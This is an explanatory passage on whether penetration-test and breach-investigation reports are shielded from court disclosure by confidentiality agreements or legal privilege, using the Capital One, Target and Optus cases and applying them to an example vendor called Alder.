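A confidentiality agreement can stop Alder's customers from publishing its test report, but it normally can't stop a court from ordering Alder to produce the report. Legal privilege offers stronger protection. In the US, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so Alder could still have to disclose a missing permission check even if a memo about it is privileged.

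Sending a report through a lawyer is often not enough to keep it confidential in a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's outside lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant, which already had a contract with the bank for similar work, to investigate. In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the people suing it. The bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the litigation. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

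Target had more success protecting its material after its 2013 breach because it ran two investigations, one for ordinary business needs and one by a separate team that helped its lawyers give advice. In 2015, a federal court in Minnesota protected most of the disputed material from the lawyers' investigation. Australian courts apply a different test, but the result for the telecoms company Optus was similar to Capital One's. In 2024, an appeal court ruled that Optus had not proved that a Deloitte report on its 2022 breach had a mainly legal purpose.

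These cases concern investigations after a breach. A routine penetration test has an even weaker claim to privilege, since its main purpose is to find and fix flaws and the company would probably commission it even if it expected no lawsuit. A vendor that offers its full report to every serious customer weakens the claim further and can't reasonably expect to keep the report from a court.

The example company should assume that an opponent may read its ordinary test report, and should give the report to the engineers who need it. If the company expects a lawsuit over the refunds, its lawyers can commission separate work to help them advise on the claim, under a new agreement, with its own budget and a short list of readers. The engineers should keep working from the ordinary report, because limiting their access to protect privilege could delay fixing the connector.
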